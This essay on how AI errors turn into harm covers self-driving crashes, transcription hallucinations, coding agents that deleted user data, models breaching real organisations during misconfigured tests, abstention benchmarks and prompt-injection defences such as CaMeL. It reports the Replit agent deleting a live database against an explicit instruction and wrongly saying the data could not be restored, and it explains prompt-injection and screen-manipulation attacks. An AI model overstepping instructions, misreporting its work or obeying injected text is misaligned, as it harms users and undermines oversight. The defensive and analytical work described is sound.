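Training and longer reasoning can make failures rarer, but the harm from the remaining failures depends on what happens next. A misreading becomes dangerous when an action follows automatically and neither a person nor another device stops it in time. Misreadings made with high confidence are more likely to go unchecked, because engineers often let only low confidence trigger a request for help. Copies of the same software share its errors, so any of them can fail in the same situation.

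The chance of severe harm from one input is roughly

P(misreading) × P(dangerous action | misreading) × P(nothing stops it | dangerous action)

where "|" means "given". Suppose a system misreads one scene in 10,000, a tenth of these misreadings lead to a dangerous action, and a separate safety device stops 99 in 100 of those actions. Severe harm then follows from one scene in ten million. If someone switches the device off, the figure rises to one in 100,000, although the model is exactly as accurate as before.

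### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system did in the last seconds before the impact.

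The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from the label and its earlier positions. It normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would stay in it, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's movement.

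Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. Suppose an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, half a second later, 5.3 metres away. It is approaching at 1.4 metres a second and will reach the path in about four seconds. If the label changes between the two measurements, the system can use only the second position and can't calculate a speed, so it may predict that the object will stay where it is.

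| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
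| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the system never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she was crossing the road. The NTSB's timeline doesn't give the system's confidence in each label, but the labels changed repeatedly, which was a sign that they were unreliable. A more cautious design could have slowed the car in response.

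The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

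The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

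The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It attributed her distraction partly to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained.

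The same misreading could plausibly be many times more dangerous in a car that lacks these checks than in one that has them. Suppose emergency braking prevents 17 of 20 such collisions, and a watchful operator prevents nine in ten of the rest. Then 1.5% of the dangerous situations end in a collision. Without the braking, and with an operator who looks away a third of the time, 40% do. These figures are rough, because the operator's success rate is invented and the two checks might fail together.

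The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. These findings cover the system's misreading only indirectly, as a risk Uber failed to manage. The NTSB does not assign blame or divide responsibility into percentages.

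The system did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks, at least partly because of a design choice and not simply because of a shortcut learned from data. Uber could also have foreseen the situation, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators said they occasionally met people crossing between junctions. Even 50,000 trips without such a death would only have shown, by the 3/n rule, that the risk was below about one in 17,000 trips.

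All of Uber's test Volvos of this model used the same system. After the crash, Uber made two changes that could reduce misreadings. The system now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for people crossing anywhere. Other changes could help prevent a misreading from killing someone. Uber ended the one-second delay, let the system brake to reduce the force of an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

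### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In San Francisco, a driverless car misread the impact itself, whereas the misreading in Tempe came before the impact. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a car operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise.

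The car had correctly identified and tracked the pedestrian before the Nissan hit her. Exponent found that she landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The car started to steer and brake about a quarter of a second before impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 miles an hour. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either.

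After an impact, the car used the object's last tracked position to determine which side had been hit. The woman was lying on the ground, and only one raised leg was visible to the lidar sensors used for this calculation. The car misclassified the impact as a side collision. It was programmed to move out of traffic after a side collision of this kind, but to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian.

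A map error made things worse. The Cruise car was already in the outermost lane, where its instructions allowed it to stop, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system looked for somewhere else to stop. In a later summary, Cruise called the map error a contributing factor but not a leading cause.

The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman and moved again 0.05 seconds later, too soon for anyone to intervene. It reached 7.7 miles an hour and came to a final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected her legs under the car but did not classify or track them. The car made its final stop because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which looked like a mechanical fault.

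The system's error was about the pedestrian's position. It had also lost the label "pedestrian", but Exponent concluded that this did not contribute to the dragging, because after a collision the system treated every object that was not a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian. A check for anything trapped underneath could have kept the car still even if the system had misjudged the side of the impact. Exponent noted that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

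According to the police report, the Nissan driver, who fled, was most at fault. The report also cited the pedestrian, who had crossed against a signal. Their actions explain the first collision, but the main cause of the dragging was the Cruise system's misreading. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that moving the car increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and may have injured her further. The investigations do not establish at which stage she suffered each injury.

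Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) stated that all 950 copies of the driving system had the fault. Based on past driving and simulations, the company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of such a collision over that distance would be only 5% to 39%, so an accident-free record would have been weak evidence that the software was safe.

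A failure that is very rare for one car can happen regularly across a large fleet. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, Cruise's estimate would imply one such collision every three and a half months to three years. Because the cars shared software, one update could correct them all. Cruise tested the new version and said it would have kept the car still in the October collision.

Cruise kept running the affected software in its other cars for about three weeks. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but Cruise did not point it out when it met state and federal regulators. The law firm found that staff had tried to show the full video, and it found no evidence of an intent to mislead. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country two days later.

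The recall's estimate covers only this fault. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was also examining two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Confident errors in targeting and transcription

Unlike either car report, a US Air Force test provides a simple comparison of confidence with accuracy, though with much less detail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program had received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

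Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was confident that it was right 90% of the time. If each answer had a confidence of 0.9 and one in four was right, the calibration error would be 0.65, and a rule that sent answers with confidence below 0.8 to a person for checking would have sent none.

The report calls the change "subtle", but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. Simpson gave no sample size, and the test caused no reported harm. The test shows how one condition for a catastrophe can arise, but not how often a military system would act on such an error. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot quoted in the same article, attributed brittleness to training on too few viewpoints. Images from more viewpoints are harder to collect for missiles than for pedestrians, because the military may have many pictures from above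 and very few from other angles.

Speech recognisers can produce text even when there is no speech to transcribe. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without language disorders. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. These inventions were more common for speakers with longer silent periods, and 38% of them were potentially harmful, such as descriptions of violence.

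Whisper writes a transcript token by token, using both the sound and the words it has already written. Silence provides little information, so common sequences of words may have more influence on the output. GPT-4 similarly tends to give probable sentences when decoding a cipher. This is a plausible explanation for the sentences Whisper invents, but it has not been established as the cause of every one.

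A reader may be unable to tell an invented sentence in a transcript from a real one. In 2024, the Associated Press reported that a medical transcription company using Whisper deleted recordings after transcribing them, citing data security. Without the recording, a doctor who later relied on the transcript would have had no direct way to check it. The evidence shows a risk to patients but doesn't prove that an invented sentence led to an injury.

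### How errors build up in agents

An agent may run many commands before anyone looks at the result. If each step works with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task, the probability of completing n steps is

pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete the 100-step task 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

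This example is not a forecast for real agents, whose errors within a task often have a common cause. If an agent misunderstood one request in 100 and got every step of that task wrong, but made no errors in the other 99 tasks, it would still be 99% reliable per step and would complete 99% of the tasks. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent repaired nine in ten of its independent errors before they mattered, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

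Completing a task and avoiding severe harm are different problems. Suppose one step in 1,000 could permanently delete something important, and an AI agent gets 1% of those steps wrong. In a 100-step task, the chance of such a deletion is about one in 1,000. A company running 10,000 of these tasks a day would expect ten deletions a day unless something stopped them. Most of its failed tasks would result in nothing worse than broken code.

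### Deleted data

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, reported that Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, had lost his files while reorganising a folder. The agent's command to create a new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and tried to move the files there one by one. Because the folder did not exist, the computer instead gave each file the same new name, so each overwrote the one before.

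Gupta's record supports calling this a misreading, because the agent treated a failed command as a successful one. It did not make the simple check of confirming that the folder existed before moving anything into it. The misreading affected every later command, so the errors were not independent, although the 37% calculation assumes they are.

A less clear case involved Replit, a company that offers a coding agent. Also in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 company executives. He had told it not to make changes without permission. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" after a database query returned nothing.

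The agent may have misread the empty result as a sign of a fault, but that would not explain why it acted against a clear instruction or why it had permission to delete live data. Its own account is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also said the data could not be restored. Lemkin restored it, but a user who believed the agent might have given up. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

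Late in 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity, another coding agent, reported that it had deleted the contents of a whole drive when he wanted it to clear one project's temporary files. It had apparently run a deletion command in the wrong location. The agent may have misread the location, or it may have understood the location but written the command badly, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which.

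These are individual reports, mostly from the people affected, so they can't show how often agents delete data. Humans also delete the wrong files. The reports show that an agent can cause lasting damage through an ordinary command, without any attacker or unusual input.

### Real intrusions during tests

Companies also test whether their models can break into computers, usually in artificial networks where outsiders can't be harmed. According to Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

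The misconfiguration was a human error that removed the barrier meant to keep the models' mistakes harmless. Separately, the models may have misread their situation. In a normal exercise, every computer within reach may be a permitted target, so a model used to such exercises could wrongly treat a real organisation's computers as part of the test. This would be a failure outside the training format, even if every technical step worked as intended.

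A successful intrusion doesn't prove that the model mistook a real target for part of a test. It might have had clear signs that the target was real and continued anyway. Investigators would need to compare its instructions with what it could observe at each step, and check whether its behaviour changed when it met evidence of a real organisation. If it recognised that evidence and carried on, better recognition of real targets would not have solved the problem. The published fact that the tests were misconfigured shows that a barrier was missing, but not why the model acted as it did.

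These intrusions also differ from the compounding example, in which an error usually makes the task fail. The models in these intrusions were capable enough to succeed at a harmful task. Greater reliability at each step would have made an intrusion into the wrong target more likely to succeed.

### The objection from real attackers

None of these cases involved tiny changes to pixels. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that researchers had concentrated on small changes to a given picture without showing that real attackers were limited to them. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over or cover it. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can often use a different picture, or crop or visibly alter the original.

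In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, that had got past a company's image-based detector. The attackers appeared to have used simple methods, such as blurring or altering a company's logo, and the researchers saw no sign that they had computed gradients. One detector can't represent all attacks, but spammers had also used simple methods when they added ordinary words to their messages.

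The lack of recorded accidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because a change designed to be invisible is hard to find afterwards, especially if nobody kept the original picture. Investigators may also record a wrong label without checking the pixels for a cause. Some attacks could therefore go unnoticed, but this is not evidence that any happened.

Another reply is that tiny changes to an input are useful for testing even if attackers seldom use them, because they expose errors that don't show up in average accuracy. But a model that resists them doesn't reliably resist other changes, such as rotating a bus in an image. Gilmer and colleagues therefore urged researchers to state what an attacker wants and can do, and to test the changes such an attacker would make.

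The easiest attack can also change. If a detector learns to catch blurred logos, attackers have more reason to try something else, and they can use gradients from open models to design it. Invisible changes are most useful when a person will inspect the picture but a machine will make the decision, because a moderator might notice a blurred logo but would not notice a change of two brightness steps.

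## Limits on what a system may read and do

Volvo's emergency braking would probably have made Uber's test car safer, even though Uber's driving system would still have misread the scene in the same way. Engineers can make other systems safer without improving the model's accuracy by having the system reject inputs the model is likely to get wrong, restricting what the model receives, or limiting the actions its output can trigger. All of these measures make the system less useful.

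### Declining to answer

A selective system answers an input only if its confidence is above a threshold. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to balance errors against refusals. Suppose a system loses 10 points for a wrong answer and 1 for a refusal. If it is right with probability p, it loses 10 × (1 − p) points on average by answering, which is less than 1 only when p is above 0.9. The system should therefore refuse whenever its confidence is below 0.9, provided that its confidence matches how often it is right.

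*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two usual measures. When every error counts equally, they are

coverage = P(the system answers)

selective risk = P(the answer is wrong | the system answers)

Suppose a model's answers to 1,000 familiar inputs fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
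| 0.95 | 600 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 45 |

If the system answers everything, 13.5% of its answers are wrong. With a threshold of 0.7, coverage is 90% and the error rate is 10%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 lowers coverage to 60% and the error rate to 5%.

Now suppose the system also receives 100 inputs from an unfamiliar source, and the model has a confidence of 0.95 on all of them but gets 75 wrong. At the threshold of 0.9, the system answers 700 inputs and gets 105 wrong, so its error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A higher threshold can't remove the unfamiliar inputs without also removing the best familiar ones. A network can easily be this confident on unfamiliar inputs, since its confidence can approach 100% far from its training data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) therefore treats selective risk as a separate quantity for each distribution a model is used on, and allows for new labelled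 examples after each change. Until those examples arrive, engineers can't measure the new error rate directly.

A better confidence score lets a model answer more questions at the same error rate, though the gain varies between sets of questions. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared having the small model Qwen-7B check its own answers with a score based on the average likelihood of each answer's words. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, self-checking cut the error rate from 36.9% to 27.1% when the model answered 80% of the questions. With the error rate held at 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions instead of 0.9%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, self-checking cut the error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5% when the model answered 80% of the questions. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when it checks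 its answer.

Leading models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from October 2026, rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals. Leaving partial answers aside, its scores imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered about 90% of the questions and got about 24% of those wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 63% and got about 7% of those wrong. If a refusal loses one point and an error loses ten, Fable 5.1 loses about 230 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 80. If each loses one point, Fable 5.1 does better, losing 32 points to Gemini's 41.

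### Unanswerable questions and missing details

Those factual questions all have answers, even if a model doesn't know them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, and others left out a necessary fact. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

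Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than ordinary versions of the same models. When the researchers removed necessary facts from maths problems, the reasoning models often invented them. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to tell the user when it isn't.

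The training format is a plausible explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for verifiably correct answers makes them more likely to give definite ones. They also tracked one model through training and found that it became worse at detecting missing facts when it learned from example conversations, possibly because few of those examples had facts missing. The exam-trained model had the same problem.

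Instructions describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models. Training can also help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline unanswerable questions and explain why, and the model also improved on two datasets that were not used in training. The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and a small language model graded their answers, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time.

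In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight much newer models on 194 multiple-choice questions they wrote based on Arctic research. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". In a second version, they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so abstaining became the only correct choice. The table shows four of the eight models. The last column is an approximate calculation from the published rates.

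| Model | Declined, right answer present | Declined, right answer removed | Accuracy when answering, right answer present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |

In the first version, which included the right answer, Astra was correct about nine times in ten when it answered, so its refusals there seem sensible. With the right answer removed, it should have declined those questions too, but its refusals rose by only 11 percentage points, and it still chose a wrong answer about a quarter of the time. Across all eight models, refusals rose by an average of 5 points, and only Astra and Fable 5.1 showed a statistically clear change. No Arctic expert checked the questions, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

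Models can do much better when the missing fact should have been in a text they were given, as in Eliav's tests on invented places and creatures.

Asking the user is often more helpful than declining. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 575 ambiguous questions, with about four possible meanings each, and 425 clear ones. The models could recognise ambiguity when asked about it, but they rarely asked a clarifying question. The dog's owner could supply the weight in a few seconds. In the Oxford medical trial, a question about the missing symptoms might have prevented some of the bad advice. However, a model that asked too many questions would be tiresome to use.

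### Operating domains and fixed commands

Engineers can also decide in advance which inputs a system should receive. For a self-driving car, the operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds, hours and weather. Coverage is the share of journeys the car can make. If 70% of the journeys people want to make stay on permitted streets, and the weather is suitable 80% of the time, coverage is about 56%.

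Limits on location are easier to enforce than limits on weather. A car can compare its position with a map, but to detect fog it has to interpret sensor data, which it can misread. If conditions change during a journey, the car also needs a safe way to stop. Pulling out of traffic is often sensible, but the car in San Francisco dragged the pedestrian while doing so. An operating domain can't exclude every unusual event on a permitted street, as the death in Tempe shows.

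For text, the equivalent is a form or a fixed set of commands. A bank's assistant might let customers write freely but convert each message into one of ten commands, such as "show balance" or "block card". The model can still choose the wrong command, but it can't do anything outside those ten, so if none of them can transfer money, a misreading can't cause a transfer. If customers pressed buttons instead, the model would have no free text to misread.

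Under these limits, customers can't get help with a problem that nobody foresaw, just as a patient filling in a form can't report a symptom it doesn't list. A restricted format doesn't guarantee a sensible answer either, since MYCIN gave dangerous advice for the cholera patient despite its strict input format.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends similar restrictions for agents. Once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers accept that such an agent can't do arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees.

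### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, a model obeys text inside the material it is processing as if the text were an instruction from its user. For example, a company might ask a model to score job applications, and an applicant might hide a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve the application. The model receives the company's request and the CV as one series of tokens, so it has to infer from the content and layout which words are instructions, and it can get this wrong.

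The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for database commands, and a carelessly written program might build a command by inserting whatever a visitor typed into a web form. The visitor could then type text that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

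In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because language models only predict the next token and don't separate data from instructions. Developers can mark text such as a CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions inside it, but these measures only make an attack less likely to work. Filters for known phrases are weak because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. He concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

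Attack success rates have nevertheless become very low in some tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, which tried 72 hidden-instruction scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with an automatic safety check, and an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without it. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automatic check, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

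By the 3/n rule, 720 independent attempts without a success would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But repeats of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that even stopping 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

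### Separating the plan from untrusted text

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, puts the separation in the software around the model. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out commands. Willison explains it with a user who wants to remind Bob about a meeting the next day and says that Bob's address is in the latest email. CaMeL handles the request roughly like this:

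1. The planning model receives only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, but doesn't pass its contents to the planning model.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from the email.
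5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that allows only trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user for approval.

If the email contains an order to delete files, nothing happens, because the program has no line that deletes files and the second model can't add one. Willison proposed the two models in 2023, but without the labels and rules. In that design, hidden text could still make the second model return an attacker's address, and the system would send the message there. The rule in step 5 also catches the error if the second model picks out a stranger's address by accident.

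This protection makes the agent less capable. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. It attributes many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. The paper doesn't give a figure for an unprotected agent, so the 67% doesn't show how much the protection lowers performance.

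Tallam and Miller also list gaps in CaMeL. It treats whatever the user types as trusted, even a harmful request that someone has tricked the user into pasting. It doesn't check the final text shown to the user, and private data can leak indirectly, for instance through how long a step takes. Running two models takes more time and money. Someone also has to write and update the rules for every tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that these rules apply to single steps and can't naturally express a requirement about a whole run. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports further weaknesses in CaMeL's defences and finds that some kinds of task require any such system to relax its protection.

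One such difficulty arises when the untrusted text contains the task itself. If a user asks an agent to follow the steps in a document, the planning model can't write the plan without reading the document.

The design is also harder to use when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. These plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

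The plan limits what the agent can do, but the second model still interprets what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content, including small pixel changes, could make this model misread the screen and send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. Rules about trusted data help little, because the same click could close a window or open a harmful website, depending on what is under the pointer.

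### Permissions, reversible actions and confirmation

David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can use, and to give the model as few tools as possible. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it processes text from that person. Under this rule, an assistant couldn't open company files while reading a stranger's email. This makes a misreading much less harmful, but it also prevents the assistant from answering a customer's email by attaching the right file.

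Narrow permissions also need upkeep. A sandbox isolates an agent's tools from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this approach as safe but high-maintenance, because engineers must configure each new capability.

Tallam and Miller propose stricter checks for actions that are harder to undo. An agent could read open data after a basic check, but would need a quick confirmation to move a user's file if the request involved untrusted data. Sending email or money would require the strictest approval. Engineers can also make some actions reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin for 30 days. That would have helped the users whose coding agents deleted their data, but a leak can't be reversed once someone has read the secret.

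Human confirmation works only if people read what they confirm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its users for permission before it runs many commands, and they approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to look more closely at a plan for a whole piece of work than at a single command.

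Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

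The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made the automatic check the default for many customers. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, it also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The company did not assign users to the two modes at random, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

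If people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, human confirmation lets through about 86 in 100, while the classifier lets through 11. Using both would let through about nine or ten if their mistakes were independent. The results were close to that, since people caught only six of the commands the classifier missed. The classifier is also a model trained on a particular format, and attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research still got past it 7% of the time after Anthropic improved it. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.
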